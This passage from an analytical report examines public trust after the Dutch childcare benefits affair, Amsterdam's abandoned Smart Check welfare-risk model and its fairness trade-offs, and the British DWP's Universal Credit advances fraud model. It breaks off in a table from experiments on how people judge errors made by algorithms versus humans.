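| Second quarter of 2021, coalition talks stall | 41% | 33% |
| Last quarter of 2022 | 25% | 21% |
| 2025 | 25% | 21% |

Trust in parliament fell by five points in the quarter of the resignation and by 12 in the next. The affair and the coalition talks were connected, so the larger second fall does not necessarily mean that the talks did more damage. In March 2021 a photographer captured a negotiator's note that mentioned a "position elsewhere" for Pieter Omtzigt, one of the politicians who had exposed the affair. Rutte wrongly denied having discussed him. Someone who lost trust over that episode could reasonably have blamed either the affair or the talks.

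The affair is a weaker explanation for the later decline in trust. Trust in parliament dropped another 16 points between spring 2021 and the end of 2022, long after the resignation. Trust in banks, large companies and health care also fell below pre-pandemic levels in 2022, which a benefits scandal can hardly explain.

Civil servants ran the benefits system, but 47% of people trusted them in 2025, about the same share as in 2018 and 2019. The share fell to 42.5% in 2022 and then recovered, while trust in politicians did not. Confidence in the judiciary was 77% in 2022, a year after the Council of State apologised to parents. People may have blamed politicians for the affair, or a loss of trust in one agency or court may not show up in answers to such broad questions.

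For *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, Snel, Engbersen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 50,473 people in five rounds, though fewer than half answered more than once. The share who trusted the national government fell from 69% in April 2020 to 29% in September 2021. Average trust fell at an almost constant rate, with no obvious break around the government's resignation, and discontent with pandemic policy rose over the same period. People with a migration background started with less trust but did not lose it faster, which they might have done if the affair's discrimination had driven the decline.

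This is suggestive but does not rule out an effect. Five survey rounds are too few to detect a short, sharp drop, and only about 3% of respondents had a non-Western migration background. The researchers did not ask about the affair, so their analysis could not separate its effect from that of the pandemic. They mention the affair, immigration and damage from gas extraction in Groningen among several issues that regained attention as the first shock faded.

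Polls from the time of the resignation are also evidence against a large immediate effect. Otjes found that the affair had not hurt the standing of Rutte, whose party looked likely to gain seats. The affair probably lowered trust somewhat in early 2021, but the available evidence does not show that it was the main cause of that decline, let alone of the record lows of 2025.

Comparing people interviewed just before and just after 15 January 2021 would be more convincing, provided no other major news broke in those days. It would still measure only the effect of the resignation, since newspapers had been reporting on the affair for more than two years.

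### Trust among the families

National averages are almost no guide to the parents' trust in government. There are about 38,000 of these parents, roughly a quarter of one percent of Dutch residents aged 15 or over. If all of them had gone from trusting the government to distrusting it, the national figure would have fallen by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Four in five parents seek compensation through SGH rather than the ministry's website, although the website can produce an offer within a month and SGH takes about three times as long. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, reports that parents also wait 180 days before SGH takes up their claim. Many may be willing to wait because they do not trust the government to judge its own mistakes. But SGH also listens to their story and works out the losses for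 them, which would appeal even to parents who trusted the ministry.

Researchers could run a stronger test by surveying parents whose risk scores fell just above or just below the cut-off for a manual check. The two groups should have been very similar, so any difference in trust would probably be due to the check and what followed. The test would leave out the many parents whom the office selected in other ways.

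The tax administration's efforts to regain trust have not yet produced measurable results. VU Amsterdam's project aims to help by interviewing people, analysing social media posts about the tax administration and holding theatre dialogues, but its description includes no findings. The tax administration can now consider hardship when it reclaims money, which removes one of the main causes of the harm.

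In 2025 the government acknowledged that another of the tax administration's risk models, known as RAM, had not met privacy and security rules, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (2025). In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported. Amsterdam had meanwhile tried to build a welfare model that would avoid discrimination.

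## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare model tested and abandoned

In 2019, as the childcare benefits affair was becoming public, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help choose which social assistance applications to investigate. To avoid another scandal, city officials picked a type of model that staff could explain, tested it for bias, consulted welfare recipients, and then tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications. The results were disappointing, and the city dropped it.

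More than half of the investigations of welfare applications under the existing process found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped Smart Check would lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer and More* (2025), the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

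### A model for the first screening

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, call applicants in for a meeting and visit their homes. Smart Check would take over the first screening and leave the rest to people. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of the income department made the final decision.

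Applications that the model did not flag went to ordinary caseworkers, who could still refer them to the investigators. The city planned training and written instructions to guard against automation bias, but there seems to be no evidence on whether these worked.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the applicant:

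log-odds = starting value + f₁(assets) + f₂(number of addresses) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the risk score, between 0 and 1. Training produces each curve f by fitting many small decision trees to one feature at a time. The model adds the values of these curves, so staff can see how much each fact raised or lowered a score. Officials who checked claims for the Dutch childcare benefits office had no such explanation. Such an explanation can't show, however, whether the past decisions used to fit the curves were sound.

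The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city sent applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

### Training on people whom staff already suspected

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Like Allegheny County's tool, the model could therefore learn any bias in past decisions.

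The past investigations were also a poor sample of applicants, because they covered only people whom staff had chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that more than half of the training cases carried the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in everyday work.

The first version of Smart Check caught roughly half of the applications that merited investigation and wrongly flagged roughly a third of the others.

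| Per 1,000 applications | If 50% merit investigation | If 7% merit investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 250 | 35 |
| Wrong flags | 167 | 310 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% | 90% |

The model distinguishes between applications equally well in both columns, but in the second column it flags 345 people, while caseworkers would flag about 70.

The mismatch also changes what a score means. If the two populations differ only in how common the label is, the correction is:

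true odds = odds from the score × (odds among applicants ÷ odds in the training data)

A score of 0.56 gives odds of 1.27. If half of the training cases carried the label, the odds there were 1, while a 7% share among applicants gives odds of 0.075. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives corrected odds of about 0.096, or a risk of roughly 9%. Flagging people at that risk makes sense if missing a case is about ten times as bad as investigating someone needlessly, which is an odd position for a city that wanted fewer investigations. To flag only people who more likely than not merited investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93. These figures are uncertain because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true share may differ.

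### Four measures of fairness, two opposite answers

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for this first version:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
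| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. As with COMPAS, the measures conflicted because the groups had different base rates. According to the labels, 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants merited investigation. These figures come from dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate, which gives the proportion who did not merit investigation (40% and 53%).

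Both base rates are far above 7%. Either the people in these figures differed from ordinary applicants, or the label covered much more than caseworkers would normally send to an investigator. The labels also don't show whether non-Dutch applicants made more errors or staff judged them more strictly.

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Officials argued that the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency, not its effect on vulnerable groups. The city's choice is reasonable when a flag can lead to a home visit and a delayed payment. It is also practical, because the city can calculate the false positive share by investigating only the people it flags, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

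However, the false positive share can hide unequal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. If the city had also lowered the share to 13.7% for non-Dutch applicants, those who did not merit investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. The difference would nearly disappear if only about 7% of each group merited investigation, because almost everyone in both groups would then have done nothing wrong.

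The first version did badly even on the city's measure. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which is unusual. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men. If the city had tested only the model, it might have assumed that its staff were neutral.

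### Reweighting the past

The team expected to lose the project unless it could correct the bias. It used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western one, and that staff labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as investigation worthy. The following weights remove the difference:

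| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to learn to give higher scores to people whose other features resemble those of non-Western applicants. We can't tell from the labels alone whether the original difference came from prejudiced caseworkers or from non-Western applicants really making more errors, perhaps because the forms are hard to complete in a second language. Reweighting corrects for the prejudice, but if the difference in errors was real, it makes the model underestimate the risk of non-Western applicants and overestimate that of Western applicants.

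Reweighting worked on the city's measure, as Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share afterwards. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents had already faced a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked for differences between parents and non-parents.

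Lighthouse Reports concluded from this that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". This claim is stronger than the theorem behind it, which rules out closing every gap at once but not narrowing them all. With the first version's error rates, the model would wrongly flag 177 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of 1,000 Dutch applicants. If one extra document allowed the city to clear 100 of those non-Dutch people and 90 of those Dutch people without losing any correct flags, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 percentage points to 10, the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 to 0.5, and the gaps in flags and in false positive shares by one point each.

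Better information can therefore reduce all the gaps at once. Reweighting adds no information about anyone, so it is much more likely to shift errors from one group to another, as it did for parents.

### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city used the reweighted model on incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the city's accounts give April as the starting month. A flag could now lead to a real investigation of the applicant.

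The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it mostly increased them, and the chance that an investigation found something hardly changed. The bias also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam, its research platform, is more favourable than Lighthouse's account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse's is more detailed, and Lighthouse published the aggregate results that the city had calculated for it.

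Part of the problem is that the pilot had no clear comparison. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two methods on the same applications. But Pulitzer Center reports that a person also reviewed each application. Both could be true if staff reviewed applications after seeing the model's result, but that wouldn't show what they would have decided without it. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to a caseworker, much as Dane County did with its printouts, would have given a clearer comparison.

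### Why the pilot went differently

The low threshold probably explains most of the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports agreed, because wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases, and thought that raising the threshold would easily have fixed the problem. The city could have tested a higher threshold without any new applicants. At 0.56, it had already flagged everyone who scored above, say, 0.7, so it had their results on file.

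The reversal of bias is harder to explain. Reweighting raises the scores of people who resemble Western applicants, so it may have overcorrected when the city used the model on a new set of people. That could explain the result for nationality, but it does not directly explain why the gap between men and women also reversed, because the city did not try to correct for gender.

The mix of applicants may also have changed between the earlier test and the pilot in the summer of 2023. The earlier test covered people who applied during the pandemic, when an unusual mix of people may have needed help. A correction that balances errors in one population may not balance them in another. If the team adjusted the weights until the gap disappeared in the earlier applications, those applications were no longer an independent test of the correction.

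Chance could also explain some of the differences. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 13.5% of the men and 16.5% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The margin of error on that three-point gap would be about 3.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If wrong flags were twice as common, the same 22% difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The city also compared several groups, which made it more likely that at least one gap would appear by chance.

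The staff who judged the flags are another possible cause, since their view of what merited investigation determined whether a flag counted as wrong. The pilot produced more wrong flags for women and Dutch people, and the city had found the same pattern in its caseworkers' own decisions. This may be a coincidence, but if staff found fault more readily with men and non-Dutch applicants, fewer of the flags on those groups would count as wrong, regardless of how the model behaved.

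There is no strong evidence for any of these explanations. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, including how it had split the data between training and testing.

### Approval from consultants, objections from clients

Before the pilot, the consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. This advisory body of up to 15 people included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and it was the closest applicants came to having a say in the design.

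City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. Its members objected to variables such as year of birth, which they considered discriminatory, and to the use of personal data without enough transparency or democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam. They also thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data to find a few irregularities. In their letter, they put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

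The team removed age and some other variables but continued the project. This partly answered the objection about discrimination but not the one about proportionality, since fraud is equally rare whichever variables the model uses. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and thought its members were afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, told reporters that its members had distrusted the project from the start, though she also considered the existing process discriminatory.

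Elected politicians had even less influence on the design. Members of the city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, after years of development. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council instead of asking it to decide. She later questioned whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact people in person.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, worse off without anyone noticing. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He suggested that the city look instead for people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that gives non-binding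 ethical advice, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The city said an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It promised a new system and said it would consult organisations that represent recipients in the meantime. Nothing links the decision to Smart Check, but recipients lost the body that had objected first, less than two years after it gave its advice.

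### Was it right to stop?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. De Koning and others on the team wanted roughly another year of testing.

Certainty was an impossible standard, because a pilot of 1,600 applications can't prove that a model treats groups equally. Another year at the same pace would have reduced the margin of error in the example above only to between 1.5 and 2 percentage points. Amsterdam's audit office had raised this issue a month earlier, in a review of how the city managed its algorithms, and had urged the executive to discuss with the city council how much certainty to seek when ruling out bias. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) shows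 that the executive accepted this advice and agreed with the auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect.

In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a blog post about the case, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) argued that the city should judge the model mainly by whether it led to better outcomes than the existing procedure. With a threshold of 0.56 it apparently did not, because it sent more people to investigators without making the investigations more productive. This was a better reason to stop than the bias, which may have been partly due to chance, and the city was right not to continue with the model in that form. It could easily have tested whether a higher threshold would have fixed the problem, but apparently did not.

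Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the pilot a failure. The pilot did fail to produce a useful model, but it worked quite well as a test of whether the model was fit for use. Testing on old applications exposed the first version's bias before it could harm anyone, and the live pilot exposed problems that the earlier tests had missed. The city estimated the cost at about €535,000, including Deloitte's fee, which is less than a quarter of the annual saving it had hoped for. Some applicants faced needless investigations during the pilot, and the city could have reduced that harm by first running the model on new applications without acting on its flags.

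Rotterdam shows what can happen without such tests. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) describes a model with 315 variables that the consulting firm Accenture built for the city and that was in use from 2018 to 2021. Rotterdam told reporters that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Outsiders found that a young mother who was not Dutch, had little money and spoke limited Dutch was among the profiles with the highest risk. By then, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city had investigated thousands of people because of high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds.

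Amsterdam was also far more open than Rotterdam. It gave reporters the model and its code, and when privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals. But its public register does not reflect the results. The entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use without explaining why the city gave it up, and still includes the claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do.

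Stopping the model also returned the first screening to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Groot Wassink said critics would rightly have blamed him for continuing with a biased algorithm, whereas nobody seems to have held him responsible for the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

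## Universal Credit in Britain: caseworkers who do not see the score

Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. DWP routinely mixes some low-scoring requests with the high-scoring ones and doesn't tell caseworkers which are which. This provides a clear comparison between the model and other ways of choosing cases, which Amsterdam's pilot lacked.

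An advance is a loan for claimants to live on while they wait up to six weeks for their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. An official audit in 2020 reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests over 18 months. DWP saw a sharp rise in fraud when the pandemic interrupted the face-to-face meetings it had required.

### From a request to a payment

DWP explains in a redacted data protection assessment that it trained the model on past claims that a fraud investigator had judged to be fraudulent or not. The model can therefore pick up those investigators' mistakes and prejudices, a risk DWP acknowledges in the assessment.

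DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, describes a model that uses live claim data to estimate the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a caseworker, who reviews the available information and approves or refuses the advance before any money is paid. DWP pays most other requests automatically, unless another fraud control picks them out. A refused applicant can appeal or ask again, and may still receive Universal Credit itself.

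The review can delay payment to people who have done nothing wrong. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, the median wait was one day for applicants who were referred by the model and then approved by a caseworker. Applicants not flagged by any fraud control were typically paid the same day. The median would still be one day if a tenth of the referred applicants had waited two weeks, so it is a poor guide to the longest waits.

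### What the caseworker knows

Much of the early public information about the design came from a threatened lawsuit. Foxglove, a group that challenges unfair uses of technology, began investigating in 2021 with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, because a DWP fraud algorithm appeared to single out people claiming disability benefits. Three years later, Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reported that caseworkers received a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases, did not see the scores, and reviewed every case themselves. Foxglove does not name the model, but the description matches DWP's account of the advances model. DWP also says it does not tell caseworkers when a referral has come from the model.

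This blind review limits automation bias, because a caseworker cannot defer to a score without seeing it. How well it works depends partly on the share of requests in the queue that are high-risk. If 19 out of every 20 were, a caseworker who knew this might treat all of them as suspicious. DWP's published accounts do not include the share for the queue as a whole, or any test of whether caseworkers can guess which requests scored highly.

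Hiding the score also has a drawback. In the Colorado child protection trial, teams seem to have used the score to save time on a family's history. British caseworkers do not have that help, and must work out what is wrong with a fraudulent request without knowing what the model detected.

Foxglove concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a review and ended its case. This is a reasonable conclusion about how caseworkers judge the requests they review. But the model still selects many of those requests for review, and a caseworker cannot wrongly refuse a request that DWP pays automatically.

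### Comparing referrals with a random sample

The low-scoring cases also help DWP to measure the model. The hit rate is the share of reviewed requests that turn out to be fraudulent. Comparing the hit rate among referrals with the rate in a random sample shows how much better than chance the model selects:

improvement over chance = hit rate among referrals ÷ hit rate in a random sample

Suppose that 100,000 people request an advance, the model refers 5,000 of them, and caseworkers recognise every fraud they review. The model could be three times better than chance in either of these situations:

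| | Fraud is rare | Fraud is common |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate in a random sample | 2% | 10% |
| Hit rate among referrals | 6% | 30% |
| Fraudulent requests referred | 300 | 1,500 |
| Legitimate requests referred | 4,700 | 3,500 |
| Share of all fraud caught | 15% | 15% |

The model refers 5% of requests and does three times as well as chance, so it catches 15% of the fraud in both columns. That ratio alone doesn't show how many legitimate applicants face a review for each fraud that DWP finds.

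DWP reports a ratio of 2.9 for 2024–25, but it says that it combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the ratio could not be higher than 2, because half of the combined sample would have the same hit rate as the referrals. DWP must therefore have weighted the sample to match all requests, or meant that it sampled the same proportion of each group.

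The fairness assessment does not give the two hit rates, but they can be roughly estimated from DWP's other figures. DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances, or at most 7.5%. If the share of fraudulent requests was also at most 7.5%, a ratio of 2.9 implies a hit rate of no more than about 22%, so at least about 78% of the people referred would have been legitimate. The true hit rate could be higher, because DWP's estimate leaves out fraud that it stopped before paying.

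Every hit rate here also depends on the caseworkers' decisions. DWP counts a referral as correct if a caseworker refused the advance, but a legitimate applicant could be refused for failing to produce a document in time. If caseworkers are too suspicious of a particular group, their refusals make the model's referrals of that group look more accurate. Blind review can't correct this, because caseworkers still see the claim. DWP could investigate it by having two caseworkers assess the same requests independently and checking where they disagree, though this would miss prejudices they share.

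### Who gets referred

DWP's fairness analyses have found differences between groups from the start. Tests reported in 2023 showed some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had removed the details that would have shown which groups fared worse.

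The assessment published in July 2025 was the first to give detailed figures. In this table, 1 means that a group did not differ from its comparison group:

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
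| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred claimants aged 45 and over more often than those aged 35 to 44, although its referrals of the older claimants were less often correct. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) puts the boundary at 35, but people aged 35 to 44 were the comparison group. The figure for people aged 66 and over stands out, but it comes from only 0.1% of the requests, since few people of that age can claim Universal Credit.

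DWP warns that a group may look risky because fraudsters pretend to belong to it. Someone might claim to be over 25 to get a larger payment, for example. This could explain a high referral rate in a group whose referrals are also more often correct, but it is a poor explanation for the over-45s. DWP accepted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. It still saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination, mainly because a person reviews every referral.

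The result for non-UK nationals depends on the definition of fairness, as it did with COMPAS and in Amsterdam. Their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, which is the kind of equality that COMPAS's vendor relied on. But a non-UK national was also at least 2.27 times as likely to face a needless review. If h is the hit rate for UK nationals, the ratio of wrong referrals per applicant is

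2.27 × (1 − 0.97h) ÷ (1 − h)

which cannot fall below 2.27. Amsterdam chose to equalise this burden, and by its standard the British model treated non-UK nationals badly.

DWP's own test is also lenient because it treats a result as good if a group's two figures are both above 1 or both below it. Couples pass because the model referred them slightly less often than single people and their referrals were less often correct. But a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as one of a single person. That ratio is much the same as for people aged 66 and over, whose result DWP considered a problem. The gap in hit rates suggests that DWP should have looked into the result for couples before calling it good, although it does not prove that the model is unfair to them, because single people may include more obvious frauds.

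The largest gap in the analysis is missing data. British equality law protects nine characteristics, but DWP had enough data to test only age. The others are disability, race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, and pregnancy or maternity. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about these, and DWP requires usable answers from at least 70% of the people the model refers. The figures for couples and illness are not substitutes for data on marriage and disability, because couples need not be married and many illnesses are not legally disabilities. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

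### A small saving and a supportive auditor

In December 2025 DWP's top official told parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that caseworkers refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Those refusals would mean that about 25,000 legitimate applicants had faced a review if the hit rate was 22%, or 133,000 if it was 5%. Saving £5 million might justify a one-day delay for 25,000 people, but a delay for 133,000 is harder to justify, especially as DWP did not tell Trendall whether the savings had covered the model's cost.

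DWP also says the model helped to more than halve advances fraud, but Schofield's figures support this only weakly. The estimate fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25, but these ranges overlap, and DWP does not measure advances fraud by checking a representative random sample. The model's direct savings of less than £1.7 million a year could explain only a small part of a fall of tens of millions. The model may also have deterred some fraud, which would not show up in the refusals.

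The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for parliament, broadly supports DWP's use of machine learning. In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), it welcomed the greater openness and encouraged DWP to keep testing new methods, but noted that the model referred older claimants and non-UK nationals too often. The Public Accounts Committee has been more critical, finding that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports. DWP wrote to the committee in July 2026 about a new assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter that September.

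### Housing benefit and the missing base rate

DWP also checks housing benefit claims with a tool called the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, which gives every recipient a risk score, according to the legal magazine Counsel. About two thirds of the claims the tool marked as high-risk over three years were reportedly legitimate.

That figure means that flags led to roughly two needless reviews for every problem found. It doesn't show whether the tool selects better than chance, because that depends on the share of all housing benefit awards that are wrong. If 10% are wrong, a tool that is right a third of the time finds errors more than three times as often as random selection would, but if a third are wrong, DWP could do equally well by drawing names at random. A random sample like the one for advances would provide an estimate of this share.

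Targeted Case Reviews, another DWP programme, check existing Universal Credit claims that seem likely to be wrong. According to the National Audit Office, they found errors in 20% of claims in 2024–25, while DWP's random checks found them in 24%. Judged by these rates alone, DWP would have found more errors by choosing claims at random. DWP replied that the reviews look for larger errors, whereas the random checks count any error of 10p or more. A fair test would use the same definition of an error for targeted and randomly chosen claims.

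IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is testing an AI model to choose claims for these reviews and that staff make all the decisions.

### Does secrecy stop fraud?

DWP argues that publishing details of its controls would help criminals avoid them. People were sharing advice on social media in 2019 about how to commit advances fraud, so the danger is real. DWP's data protection assessment gives the same reason for not consulting the public about the model. Its entry in the algorithm register withholds 17 items, including the model's design, its training data and how often DWP uses it.

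Critics reply that without such information, nobody can check whether the model is fair. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, also told Trendall that departments are in effect "marking their own homework". People can appeal if a department refuses a freedom of information request, but they have no similar way to challenge gaps in the algorithm register.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the model's inputs and threshold, because a fraudster who knew them could adjust a false claim to get a lower score. It is much weaker for overall figures, such as how many people the model refers each year and what share of them are fraudulent, because these would not show a fraudster what to change.

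DWP's inconsistent handling of information requests also weakens its argument. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud detection since 2018. DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part. It refused two requests for fairness or equality assessments of the advances model in early 2024, then gave the February 2024 analysis to someone else that August. In four cases, it released documents only after the requester complained to the information regulator. This inconsistency mainly disadvantaged people who did not know how to press their request, since a determined fraudster could also have complained.

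The requests did reveal that DWP sends caseworkers random low-risk cases without telling them. They also led to the release of data protection assessments for four more models for detecting undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing fraud and undeclared savings.

One possible compromise is to show secret material to an outside body. The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, examined classified information about the advances model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, August 2026) reported that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor and that EU citizens with protected rights faced no increased risk of disadvantage. But a model that leaves out nationality can still refer groups unequally, as the first version of Amsterdam's model did. DWP's figures for 2024–25 showed a large gap for non-UK nationals as a whole.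 The gap may be smaller for EU citizens, or retraining may have reduced it, but the IMA's public summary gives no figures to check either possibility.

Members of parliament have repeatedly linked this secrecy to public trust. The Public Accounts Committee warned in 2022 that the secrecy "risks eroding public trust in the benefit system". The warning is plausible, but the committee did not cite a survey of claimants, many of whom may not know that the model exists.

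In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals had proved correct, and how the rates differed between protected groups. DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is consistent with using AI to send claims to a caseworker for review first, but DWP gave none of the figures requested.

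## Experiments on how people judge official errors by machines and by humans

National surveys could not isolate the effect of the Dutch childcare benefits affair on trust, but experiments can isolate a single cause. Researchers describe an official error and randomly assign participants to read either that an algorithm made it or that a person did. Apart from chance, any difference between the two groups' answers then comes from the wording. The drawback is that participants are reacting to a short text about someone else's benefits.

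### From one wrong decision to the next agency

*Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports 13 studies with 3,724 people, all preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data). In one study, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. An algorithm had made the calculation, but some participants read that "a person" had. Participants then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky would make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

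The other studies used the same method with different stories:

| Story | Participants | Next algorithm will err | Next person will err | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care hours in Arkansas | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Universal Credit in Britain | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
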